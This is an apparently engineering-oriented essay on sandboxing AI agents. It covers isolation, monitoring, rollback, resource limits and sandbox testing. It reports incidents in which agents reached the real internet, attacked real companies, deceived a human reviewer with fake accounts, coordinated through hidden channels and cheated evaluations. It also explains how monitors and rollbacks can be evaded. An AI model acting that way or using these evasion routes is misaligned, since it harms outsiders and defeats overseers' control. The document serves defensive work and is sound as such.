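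Saved memory weakens this arrangement. Many agents keep notes, project instructions or the state of scheduled tasks from one session to the next. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. A reset doesn't remove the instruction if the operators keep the notes outside the part they reset. The simplest rule for the test-repairing agent is to keep no memory between repairs. To let the agent remember lessons, the team should review each new note like a code change and keep old versions, so that a rollback can restore the memory too.

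Fast rollback can also weaken isolation. DeltaBox, which restores a sandbox in about two milliseconds, runs many attempts at one task inside a single virtual machine. Dong and colleagues give each attempt its own process and layer of file changes, but all attempts share a kernel and a network proxy, so code that takes over the kernel in one attempt could interfere with the rest. E2B and a similar system, CubeSandbox, usually give each attempt a whole virtual machine, and took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds to restore one in the same tests. Sharing a machine is reasonable when one agent tries several repairs of the same code. Separate machines are well worth the half-second delay when sandboxes serve different customers or run packages that might attack the kernel.

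Copies restored from one memory snapshot also start with the same credentials, so the runtime should issue each copy a new token before it resumes.

### Monitoring and reversibility

Operators can use a good log to choose which snapshot to restore. If the log shows that a malicious package was installed at 14:10, they can return to the 14:05 snapshot and keep the morning's work. Without the log they have to guess, and to be safe they would choose an earlier snapshot and lose more work.

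Reversibility in turn reduces the delay that monitoring causes, because an action that operators can undo doesn't have to wait until it is recorded. This is why Airlock holds new encrypted connections but not file accesses. The most file-intensive run that Abdollahi and colleagues tested made about 236,000 file requests. If the requests had waited one after another for 0.26 seconds each, as connections do, the run would have taken 17 hours longer. Recording them in the background added 0.16 seconds.

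Reversibility conflicts with monitoring when operators clean up. A malicious program that exists only in memory disappears when its microVM stops, along with any proof of what it was doing. OpenAI similarly lost the agents' message board when it rebuilt its package server in July.

Operators should therefore pause a suspect microVM and cut off its network, then copy its disk and memory to storage that no agent can reach before discarding the microVM. The logs should already be on another machine. The saved copy needs careful handling because it may contain source code, live tokens and the malicious program, which would start again if someone resumed the copy.

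A rollback can also be an attack. Someone who controls the host could replace a disk with an older copy. The old copy is genuine, so encryption doesn't reveal the switch, but it lacks the most recent records and rule changes. Abdollahi and colleagues built a prototype that adds a protected file system, ShieldFS, to Airlock. Each time it saves data, ShieldFS registers a fingerprint of the disk's new state with an outside service and waits for confirmation. An older copy doesn't match the latest fingerprint, so the system detects the switch when it opens the disk.

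Legitimate rollbacks belong in the outside log as well. Without an entry for the rollback, an investigator may find a record of a package installation but no package, and suspect tampering.

### How long to keep snapshots

Suppose a system takes a snapshot every five minutes and keeps the latest 288, which cover 24 hours. An agent corrupts a database table, and someone notices 30 hours later. The oldest remaining snapshot dates from six hours after the damage, so all 288 contain the corrupted table.

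n snapshots taken t minutes apart reach back about n × t minutes. This span has to exceed the detection delay plus the operators' response time, because old snapshots keep expiring while the operators investigate. An alert should therefore automatically pause snapshot deletion.

Keeping fewer snapshots from further back extends the reach at little cost:

| Age of the snapshots | Interval | Number kept |
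| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 |
| Up to 2 days | 1 hour | 48 |
| Up to 60 days | 1 day | 60 |

This schedule needs 132 snapshots and reaches back two months. For the table corrupted 30 hours ago, it still keeps a copy made at most an hour before the damage. Sixty days of history is reasonable because about 40 days passed between OpenAI first noticing the message board and its first clean-up.

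Storage is the main constraint. If each snapshot includes a full 6 GiB of memory, 288 snapshots take about 1.7 TiB. Saving only the changes takes much less space, but a later snapshot may depend on an earlier one, so deleting the wrong file can make several snapshots unusable. DeltaBox deletes a saved memory image only when no snapshot that is still needed depends on it.

DeltaBox's other ways of saving space suit a search better than an investigation. It deletes snapshots that the search can no longer return to, but the agent may have done the harm in one of those abandoned attempts, so operators should exempt any flagged run from automatic deletion. Snapshots taken after read-only actions made up 77% of the total in a typical run, and DeltaBox can skip them. Skipping them loses nothing an operator would want to restore, but the log still has to cover read-only actions because reading a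 password file is one.

The test-repairing agent needs little of this, because each repair lasts at most an hour and starts from a clean copy. Its usual snapshots and a copy of any suspicious final state are enough. The longer schedule is for systems that keep running after a repair ends, such as the package mirror.

### Resource limits and monitoring

A limit on how fast an agent can act gives its monitors time. A simple bound illustrates this:

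irrecoverable loss ≤ r × (D + R) × s

Here r is the maximum number of outside requests per minute, D is the detection delay in minutes, R is the response time in minutes, and s is the share of requests with irreversible effects. The bound is an illustration, and nobody has tested it against real incidents. In the examples below, every request is irreversible, so s is 1.

| Case | Requests per minute | Minutes until the agent stops | Requests that get out |
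| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose rate limit | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Strict rate limit | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Loose limit, faster response | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Strict limit, 40 days unnoticed | 1 | 57,600 | 57,600 |

Because the terms multiply, a builder can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. Holding nine out of ten requests until someone has checked them cuts s to 0.1, which helps as much as the strict rate limit, but no sensible rate limit can offset a delay of weeks.

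The schedule of checks partly determines D. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system in which one layer is a reviewing model. For frontier training runs, NDTV Profit reports, this model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. A turn can be long, so this schedule sets no maximum delay in minutes. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With checks every 30 minutes, the delay between a harmful act at a random moment and the next check would be at most 30 minutes, and 15 on average.

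OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its current monitors. The Tribune reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. A real response that quick could have prevented the breach. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

A rate limit can also slow detection. Suppose a monitor raises an alert after 20 suspicious requests, and operators take ten minutes to respond. At ten requests a minute, the alert comes after two minutes, and 120 requests get out before operators respond. At one a minute, the alert comes after 20 minutes, and 30 get out. Making the limit ten times stricter therefore cuts the number of requests that get out only to a quarter. A monitor that looks for bursts of traffic may never raise an alert at the lower rate, so it should also count requests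 over the whole run.

The bound fails when a single request can do all the harm. A cloud key fits in one short message, and whoever receives it can use it long after the agent has stopped, so keys need to be kept out of the sandbox. Rate limits work much better for bulk data. At 1 KB per request, sending out 5 MB of source code takes 5,000 requests, and an agent limited to ten a minute would have sent 8% of the code after 40 minutes. Larger requests would send it faster, so the limit has to cover the size of requests as well as their number.

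The rate has to include every agent running at the same time. Ten repairs, each with a limit of ten requests a minute, can together send 100 a minute. R should also run until the harm stops, which may be some time after the microVM shuts down.

Resource limits can hinder monitoring if the recorder shares the agent's allowance. An agent that fills the disk may leave no room for the log, and one that uses up the memory may cause the kernel to kill the recorder. The recorder therefore needs its own memory and storage, even though this leaves less for the agent. In Airlock's test set-up, the supervising machine took one of the three processor cores and 1 GB of the 3 GB of memory.

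### Resource limits and reversibility

Reversibility makes strict limits more practical. If a limit proves too low, the developer can raise it on the frozen repair and continue, losing little work. Limits also help rollback, because an agent that can write only 20 GiB can't produce a snapshot much larger than that.

But easy resets also allow many attempts at getting past a restriction, which raises the risk that one succeeds. If each of n independent attempts has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, that is about 63%. To keep it below 5%, the operator would have to stop after 51 attempts.

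Slow resets used to put some limit on how many attempts a model could make. At E2B's measured speed, 1,000 restores take about seven minutes, but DeltaBox needs less than two seconds. It can also start 64 copies from one snapshot in 0.6 to 5 milliseconds each. With resets this fast, the only natural limits on the number of attempts are the model's speed and price. Models may also use more of the attempts they get, as OpenAI found with its more persistent model.

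In Anthropic's prompt injection benchmark for Claude Opus 4.7, attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts. As a rough comparison, the formula gives 9.5% for 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each. The measured figure is lower, which is surprising, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who doesn't.

Rounding could explain the whole gap. If the true rate for a single attempt were 0.055%, Anthropic would report it as about 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts would succeed 5.4% of the time. Differences between the tasks could also explain it. Suppose each attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding on 7% of the tasks, and the rest are completely safe. The average for one attempt is again about 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only 5.3% of all tasks, because repetition achieves nothing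 on the safe ones. Anthropic's published figures don't show which explanation is right.

The formula is therefore only a guide. It overstates the danger if the same reliable barrier blocks most attempts, and understates it if agents learn from earlier attempts, as OpenAI's did through their message board. The benchmark also measures attackers trying to manipulate a model, so its results are weak evidence about a model trying to leave a sandbox.

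To ease this conflict, the host should keep its count of the agent's attempts outside the sandbox. If a rollback also resets the counter, the agent gets a fresh allowance each time, and the same is true of its token and spending budgets. If the monitor stops a run for probing a restriction, the run should not restart automatically. The agent also should not receive the usual note about what the rollback removed, because the note would help its next attempt to get around the sandbox.

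### Resource limits and isolation

Isolation makes resource limits enforceable, because an agent that can't reach the host can't raise its own limits. Limits also strengthen the isolation between sandboxes on the same host. Without them, one microVM could ruin another's test results by using all the host's memory, even if neither can read the other's files.

Sharing hardware also lets information pass between isolated programs. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs in separate virtual machines may share. One program's activity changes how quickly another's data loads, so a program can send a message by varying its activity, and another can read it by timing how long its own data takes to load. Lampson described leaks of this kind in 1973, and agents can now use them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published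 in October 2026, lists communication between isolated tasks among the findings of the red-teaming agents the company uses to attack its own defences. According to Engadget, the agents did this by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

OpenAI responded by adding monitoring checks for signs that models are trying to collaborate. These may catch agents that write about their plans or run unusual timing programs, but they don't close the channel. Abdollahi and colleagues likewise accept that competition for hardware could carry a signal out of Airlock.

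Some resource controls worsen leaks between sandboxes. If a host lends idle processor time to any sandbox that can use it, code in one sandbox can detect when the others are busy by measuring its own speed. Fixed shares reveal less, but they leave hardware idle and don't necessarily separate the cache. Even a slow channel can leak a small secret, since a 256-bit key takes less than three seconds to send at 100 bits a second.

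Giving each sandbox its own machine removes the shared processor but costs much more. The company with ten simultaneous repairs would need ten hosts instead of one. The expense makes sense when customers don't trust each other or when agents in an evaluation must not exchange answers. The ten repairs can share a host because their sandboxes contain only the same company's code, have no valuable keys and have no internet access through which a neighbouring sandbox could pass on anything it learned.

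## What a sandbox without one of the properties still protects

Many agents run without one of the four properties. A company may want an agent to update a live stock database, which staff can't restore to yesterday's state without erasing today's orders. A developer may run a coding agent directly on her laptop because a microVM seems like too much trouble. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on which harm matters most. An agent can leak data, corrupt files or records, cause an outage or a large bill, or fail in a way nobody can explain.

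### Without reversibility

An agent's mistakes on a live system take effect immediately, even if its operators isolate, monitor and limit it well. Isolation still protects secrets and resource limits still protect the system from overload, so the main risk is corruption.

A log lets staff detect a wrong record, identify the agent and the request behind it, correct the record by hand and change the rule that allowed the mistake. Whether they can recover the old value depends on what the log contains. Suppose an agent manages a shop's stock counts. If it wrongly adds 10 to every count, staff can read the logged command and subtract 10. If it sets every count to zero, the command doesn't show what the old counts were, so staff have to count the stock again unless the log also saved the old values.

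The old value isn't always the right one to restore, either. If a count was 40 before the mistake and the shop has sold three items since, the correct figure is 37. Staff have to combine the log with later sales one record at a time, so the work grows with the number of wrong records. If the agent can change five records a minute and staff take 40 minutes to stop it, the loss bound from the previous section allows 200 wrong records. At two minutes each, correcting them takes nearly seven hours. At 100 changes a minute, the same delay allows 4,000 wrong records, which would take one person more than three weeks of full-time work to correct.

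The best substitute is to stop the agent from changing live data directly. It can work on a copy and propose changes, which a separate program applies after a check or a delay. If the agent has to write to the live system, the company can let the agent's database account add and update records but not delete them. An update can still overwrite good data, so the company also needs a backup that the agent can't reach.

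The test-repairing agent would have this problem if its tests ran against a server that several teams share, because rolling back the server would destroy the other teams' work. The agent's team could make it label every row it adds and allow it to change only rows with its own label. The team could then clean up after a bad repair by deleting the labelled rows.

Logs can't recover data once no copy remains, as some companies found when agents deleted their production data. Working without reversibility stops being acceptable when one action can destroy the only copy of something, or when a wrong record, such as a dose in a hospital's prescription system, can cause harm before anyone corrects it. A wrong stock count can usually be corrected a few days later without harm.

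### Without resource limits

An isolated agent with no resource limits still can't read the company's keys or enter its other systems, and its operators can still see what it did. But it can use up any resource it shares with other programs. On a laptop, a runaway test suite may freeze the developer's editor. If memory runs out, the kernel may kill the editor instead of the tests, and the developer loses her unsaved work.

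Strong isolation doesn't imply protection against this. Airlock, for example, doesn't defend against denial of service.

Local sandboxes for coding agents mainly control access. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox in terms of what the agent may read, where it may write and whether it may use the network. Those rules don't limit how much memory, processor time or disk space a permitted program uses. On Linux, control groups set those limits, and they are separate from the sandboxing tool bubblewrap. Anyone who relies on Claude Code, Codex or a similar tool should therefore look for a setting that limits the specific resource, rather than assume the sandbox does. If there isn't one, a developer on Linux can start the whole tool inside a control group with its own memory limit.

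A disposable machine of fixed size can replace most of the individual limits. Suppose a company rents a virtual machine with 4 cores, 8 GB of memory and a 20 GB disk, and runs nothing else on it. A program that fills the memory can crash only that machine. The cloud provider deletes the machine after an hour, using a timer that the agent can't reach. The agent must not have credentials for renting more machines or enlarging this one, because it could then get around the fixed size.

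The machine's size doesn't limit what the model costs. Suppose the machine costs 20 cents an hour and the agent uses $5 of model time an hour. If the timer fails and a repair runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the machine costs $12.60 and the model $315. The company therefore also needs a spending ceiling at the model's provider, such as a prepaid balance that stops further requests when it runs out. A billing alert is a poor substitute because staff might not read it until Monday.

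This arrangement also limits how long the agent can search for a way out, because searching mostly uses tokens. But it doesn't protect services outside the machine. OpenAI's agents crashed a package server from inside separate containers, and they could have done the same from separate rented machines.

Several agents on a shared host need finer resource limits, and so does an agent that can start others, but one agent on its own prepaid machine can do without them.

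### Without monitoring

A narrow computation can be safe even if nobody watches it. Suppose an insurer wants an agent to calculate the average repair cost, in pounds, from a file of claims. Each run gets a new container with a copy of the file, no network access, no credentials and a time limit. A small program outside the container rejects any output except one whole number from 0 to 999. The insurer then deletes the container. Unless the code breaks out of the container, that number is its only effect on the outside.

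The output has to be small because it is the only remaining way to leak data. A choice among 1,000 numbers carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 26 runs. A free-text answer of 2,000 characters, at roughly 6 bits each, could carry 12,000 bits, enough for more than 40 such keys. If the recipient isn't allowed to see the claims file, the insurer should ban free text and limit the number of runs.

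The output check catches impossible answers but not plausible wrong ones. It also can't detect failed attacks. A malicious package in the container's image might try to send out the claims file on every run. Each attempt fails because the container has no network access, so nobody learns that the package is malicious, and another team may later install it on a machine with internet access.

Spot checks can replace part of the monitoring. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 calculations a day and 2% of the results are wrong. If staff recalculate 20 randomly chosen results a day by another method, and errors are independent, they have a 33% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and a 94% chance by the end of a week. By then, the insurer will have produced about 140 wrong results.

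A spot check shows that a result is wrong but not why, because the container no longer exists. If the insurer keeps the input file, the agent's code and the exact version of the image, it can repeat a suspicious run with full monitoring, although a fault that depends on timing may not recur.

The test-repairing agent doesn't fit this pattern because its output is a code change that may be thousands of characters long, no simple range check can show that the change is correct, and the company's other machines will run it. An unmonitored container is no longer acceptable once the agent has a network connection, credentials or memory between runs, or once someone executes its output.

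### Without isolation: what version control and checkpoints restore

Many developers run a coding agent under their own login, with Git and a log of the agent's commands as their main protection. Git handles ordinary mistakes well. If the agent breaks a function, the developer can compare the new version with the last commit and restore the old one. But the agent can delete the local Git history, so the developer needs a second copy of the commits on a server where the agent can't delete them.

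Some coding tools also save their own checkpoints, but restoring one may not undo every change. According to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding Claude Code to a checkpoint undoes edits Claude made with its file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which covers the company's kit for building agents, names the three tools whose changes it tracks: Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. An older version of Anthropic's documentation also lists a same-session restriction. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*, the documentation for a competing tool, describes the same limitation for shell commands, citing those that delete, move and copy files.

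Suppose the coding agent edits three source files with its editing tool. It then uses the shell to install a package, delete a folder of test data and run a formatter that rewrites 40 other files. Rewinding restores the three source files, but the new package and the formatter's changes remain, and the folder is still missing. The project is now in a state that never existed during the session, so tests may fail for reasons unrelated to the original fault.

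Git would restore the 40 files and the folder if the developer had committed them, but probably not the package. A checkpoint is convenient for undoing a bad edit, but the developer should still commit everything before the agent starts.

Neither Git nor a checkpoint helps with disclosure, although the log may show which keys the developer has to replace.

### AISI's agents on the live internet

AISI gave the agents in its July 2026 hacking exercises full internet access, partly so they could download tools. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* confirms that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

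AISI's incident report finds unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Its figures imply that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. Its task was to break into a simulated network. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent chose a real target after finding an email domain in its sandbox's record of address lookups and noticing that a developer on GitHub used the same domain. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a machine in the exercise.

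The agent submitted a malicious code change to one of these projects and, under false names, sent emails with harmful files attached. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, publicly warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless, argued with him, and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the proposal.

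The student's warning came before the maintainer's refusal, which AISI's account emphasises. A diagram that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report shows that another user was suspicious and ran the agent's code in a sandbox, which the agent could briefly access. Without this isolation on the user's side, the agent might have had access to the user's computer.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, and the diagram's timeline of the main attack covers 34.5 hours. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation as it ran, so it didn't notice until July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes of the alert and had ended all the runs within an hour.

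AISI then used saved transcripts to work out what had happened. Staff searched all the runs with automated tools and reviewed them by hand. They found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, and that later agents had reused its accounts. AISI could tell GitHub what to remove and contact the people the agents had targeted. But it couldn't reset GitHub as it could a virtual machine, so the clean-up depended on the site's cooperation.

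The transcripts also made later experiments possible. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the agent submitted its malicious change, this time with a simulated internet. They changed the information available to the model and recorded whether it still attacked. They describe the model's written reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident.

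None of this protected the maintainer at the time. If the maintainer had accepted the change, people who installed the software could have run the agent's code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) also lists running out of tokens among the reasons Mythos 5 never solved the exercise in these runs. If the comment is right, an ordinary resource limit helped end attacks that AISI hadn't yet noticed.

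Better network rules would have been a more reliable protection. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and a set of approved download sites might have met the need for tools, though it would have made the evaluation somewhat less realistic. AISI says it judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough. One sign that it should have came a week before the alert, when AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

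### Instructions as a substitute for isolation

AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. A similar test by Järviniemi and colleagues suggests that a clearer instruction might have reduced the risk without removing it. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

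That is a large improvement, and the same instruction might work better in the original task description, where a model's rules would normally appear. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for a control that has to replace a boundary. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

A better-behaved model is another possible substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among later Anthropic models, the rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But those models were also more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop is a real improvement.

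When explaining why they stopped, Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as a blocked email port or a test for human users that prevented it from opening an account. Mythos 5 would probably stop less often as it became better at getting past these obstacles, but a firewall that allowed no connection to GitHub would have stopped it whether or not it had improved.

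Monitoring can't fully replace isolation here either, because an agent's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 often claimed on weak evidence that its targets were simulated. For example, it took the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. According to an Anthropic analysis cited by Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's after-the-fact monitor probably wouldn't have flagged a separate Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

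A reviewer that judges the evidence separately might do better. When the researchers asked models directly whether the attack would harm a real person, most consistently answered yes, including some that went on to attack. Mythos 5 usually gave the right answer only after the researchers added about four of the clarifying statements. This is another reason to keep the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and to use a different model for the review.

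Only another form of isolation can replace a sandbox's isolation. A developer can run the agent on a spare computer that holds no secrets, or under a separate account that can read only one project. Running an agent without any of these is tolerable only if everything it can read is harmless to disclose and everything it can contact belongs to the developer, which is rarely true of a laptop with a saved email login.

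### Whether isolation comes first

AISI's incident supports the view that builders should start with isolation, because an isolation boundary doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack in time. The monitoring and logs worked well once someone looked, but by then the agent had already contacted real people.

The opposing argument is that a boundary can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic describes four incidents in hacking evaluations built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Without the transcripts, Anthropic would have had little basis for that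 conclusion.

A rough calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. If a boundary works for an average time g before a gap opens, and someone closes the gap after an average time d, then the boundary is open for this share of the time:

share of time open = d / (g + d)

Suppose a gap opens in the boundary after two years on average. If nobody monitors the boundary, the gap stays open until an annual review finds it, six months later on average, so the agent has a way out 20% of the time. If monitoring leads staff to close the gap within a day, the figure falls to about 0.14%. With no boundary, the agent always has a way out, however good the monitoring is. In this example, isolation alone cuts exposure to a fifth, and monitoring then cuts it by a further factor of about 150.

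The figures are invented, and they measure the opportunity for harm, not harm itself. If disclosure is the main fear, isolation should come first, because a key can leak during even a one-day gap. Monitoring should come second, to keep gaps short.

Other risks call for prioritizing the properties in a different order. A developer whose code is already public and whose machine holds no secrets may care most about losing work, so she should start with commits and backups. A team on a shared server with harmless data may need memory limits first. An evaluator needs monitoring even when isolation works, since a score means little if nobody can tell whether the agent solved the task or copied the answer.

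Leaking source code is the one harm the test-repairing agent could do that the company couldn't undo. If the team had to simplify its set-up, it should therefore give up isolation last. It could most easily do without memory snapshots, because the agent can restart a failed repair.

| Missing property | Harms that stay bounded | Harms that don't | Outside control that can stand in | No longer acceptable when |
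| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | Disclosure, overload and unexplained events | Corruption, especially lost data | Work on a copy, delayed changes, logs with old values, separate backups | One action can destroy the only copy, or an error does harm before anyone can correct it |
| Resource limits | Disclosure and damage to other systems | Outages, large bills and unsaved work | A fixed-size disposable machine, a timer outside it and a prepaid balance | Agents share a host, can start other agents or can overload a shared service |
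| Monitoring | Disclosure and outside damage, if there is no network and the output is small | Plausible wrong answers and failures that recur unexplained | Output checks, spot checks and runs that staff can repeat | The agent gets a network, credentials or memory, or someone executes its output |
| Isolation | Mistakes in committed files; logs help explain what happened | Disclosure, damage to uncommitted files and effects on outsiders | A spare computer without secrets, or a restricted account | The agent can read anything confidential or contact anyone else's systems |

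## Testing a sandbox before and during use

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached the real internet during hacking tests that were meant to have no outside connection. The security company Irregular built or ran all of these tests. The specialists involved missed a fault that they would probably have found by attempting one outside connection from each machine in the environment.

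### Environments that were supposed to be sealed

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. Claude's prompt described the environment as offline, and both Anthropic and Irregular believed it was, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

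In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 found instructions to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. It published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

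The assumption that the made-up names were harmless was therefore also false. Anyone who builds such a test should check that its fictional companies and packages don't exist outside the test.

Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic has since withdrawn its early judgement that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. It now thinks Claude was biased towards believing it was in a simulation and reckless in pursuing its task. But the company still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

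Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company has added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. An instruction still applies when the firewall fails, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

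Meta made the same false assumption about its connection. In a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and it denied that the model had escaped a sandbox. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) has written to Meta's chief executive to question the company's containment and its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time.

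Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered systems at three companies in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one fictional target again shared its name with a real company, and Gemini guessed a password there. In the other two cases, it found login details in public repositories. In TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google's Heather Adkins said the model had believed the sites were within its task. She also said that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the incidents and that Irregular had changed its testing processes.

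Google also said it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a generous reading, because the boundary didn't keep Gemini from logging in. In all three cases, Gemini stopped only afterwards, through its own judgement.

Irregular says it has fixed all known issues. In its post-mortem, the company argues that a full test of a model's hacking ability needs internet access, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the post-mortem doesn't give the total number of incidents. One sandbox supplier's mistake can affect all its customers at once. A customer may not be able to read the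 supplier's firewall rules, but it can ask to run a connection test.

### Trying forbidden reads and connections

An isolation test should run exactly as the agent does, with the same image, account and token. To test file isolation, the team puts marked decoy files where the agent should have no access, such as on the host's disk and in another repair's workspace, and tries to read and change them.

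To test network isolation, the team sets up its own server on the internet and tries to reach it from inside the sandbox by name, by numerical address, over IPv6 and through DNS lookups. It then checks the server's log, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. A request can arrive even if the firewall drops the reply. The team should also run the same test script from a machine with open access, where every attempt should succeed. Otherwise, it could mistake a failure caused by a mistyped address for a successful block.

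Testing a shared service, such as a package mirror, takes two sandboxes. The team tries to leave a marker on the mirror from the first sandbox, then looks for it from the second. The team should try every method the mirror might accept, including folder names and requests for made-up package names. Testing only the upload function isn't enough, because OpenAI's agents wrote messages as folder names. The team should also check whether the mirror passes the made-up names on to the public registry, and whether it accepts an expired or altered token.

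A script finds only the gaps its author thought of. Ready-made probes exist, such as ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe*, but a general tool has no list of the internal services a particular company runs. Anthropic therefore asks its outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. The model has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People watch closely, there is no internet access, and ideally the whole test runs inside a second sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench uses virtual machines for this outer layer.

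### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week simulated attack on a staging copy of AISI's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's shell access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

AISI compared three methods. In the first, a coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws turned out to be minor, impossible to exploit or already mitigated elsewhere. It also took the most labour, because the most experienced engineers had to spend so much time sorting the reports.

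In the second, an agent attacked the staging platform on its own. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. Both found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they think routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000. Neither figure includes staff time.

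The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the host machines, flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic. A team with only the basic system could have concluded from the lack of alerts that the agent had done nothing suspicious.

This is one organisation's account of its own platform, and AISI doesn't report how many flaws the models missed. But the exercise was cheap, and a company with a staging environment could copy the second method fairly easily. It should fix the flaws it finds before repeating the test with a more capable model.

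### Timing the alert and the stop

The team tests monitoring by staging a harmless violation. A test run might read a decoy password file and then try repeatedly to reach an address that isn't on the allowlist. The team records when the violation happened, when the alert appeared, when a person responded, when the microVM froze and when the mirror began rejecting the run's token. The last two times matter most, because a token can still work after the machine that held it has stopped.

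The engineer on duty shouldn't know that an alert is a drill, and some drills should happen at night. On June 27, OpenAI's alert worked and its staff traced the cause, but they let the evaluation continue. This response would have passed a test that ended when the alert appeared.

The team should repeat the drill with the act spread over an hour, which a monitor that looks for bursts could miss, and again with the act delegated to a sub-agent, which a monitor that reads one session at a time could miss. It should also stop the tracer to check that the system pauses the repair, and try to change an old log entry from both the microVM and its host.

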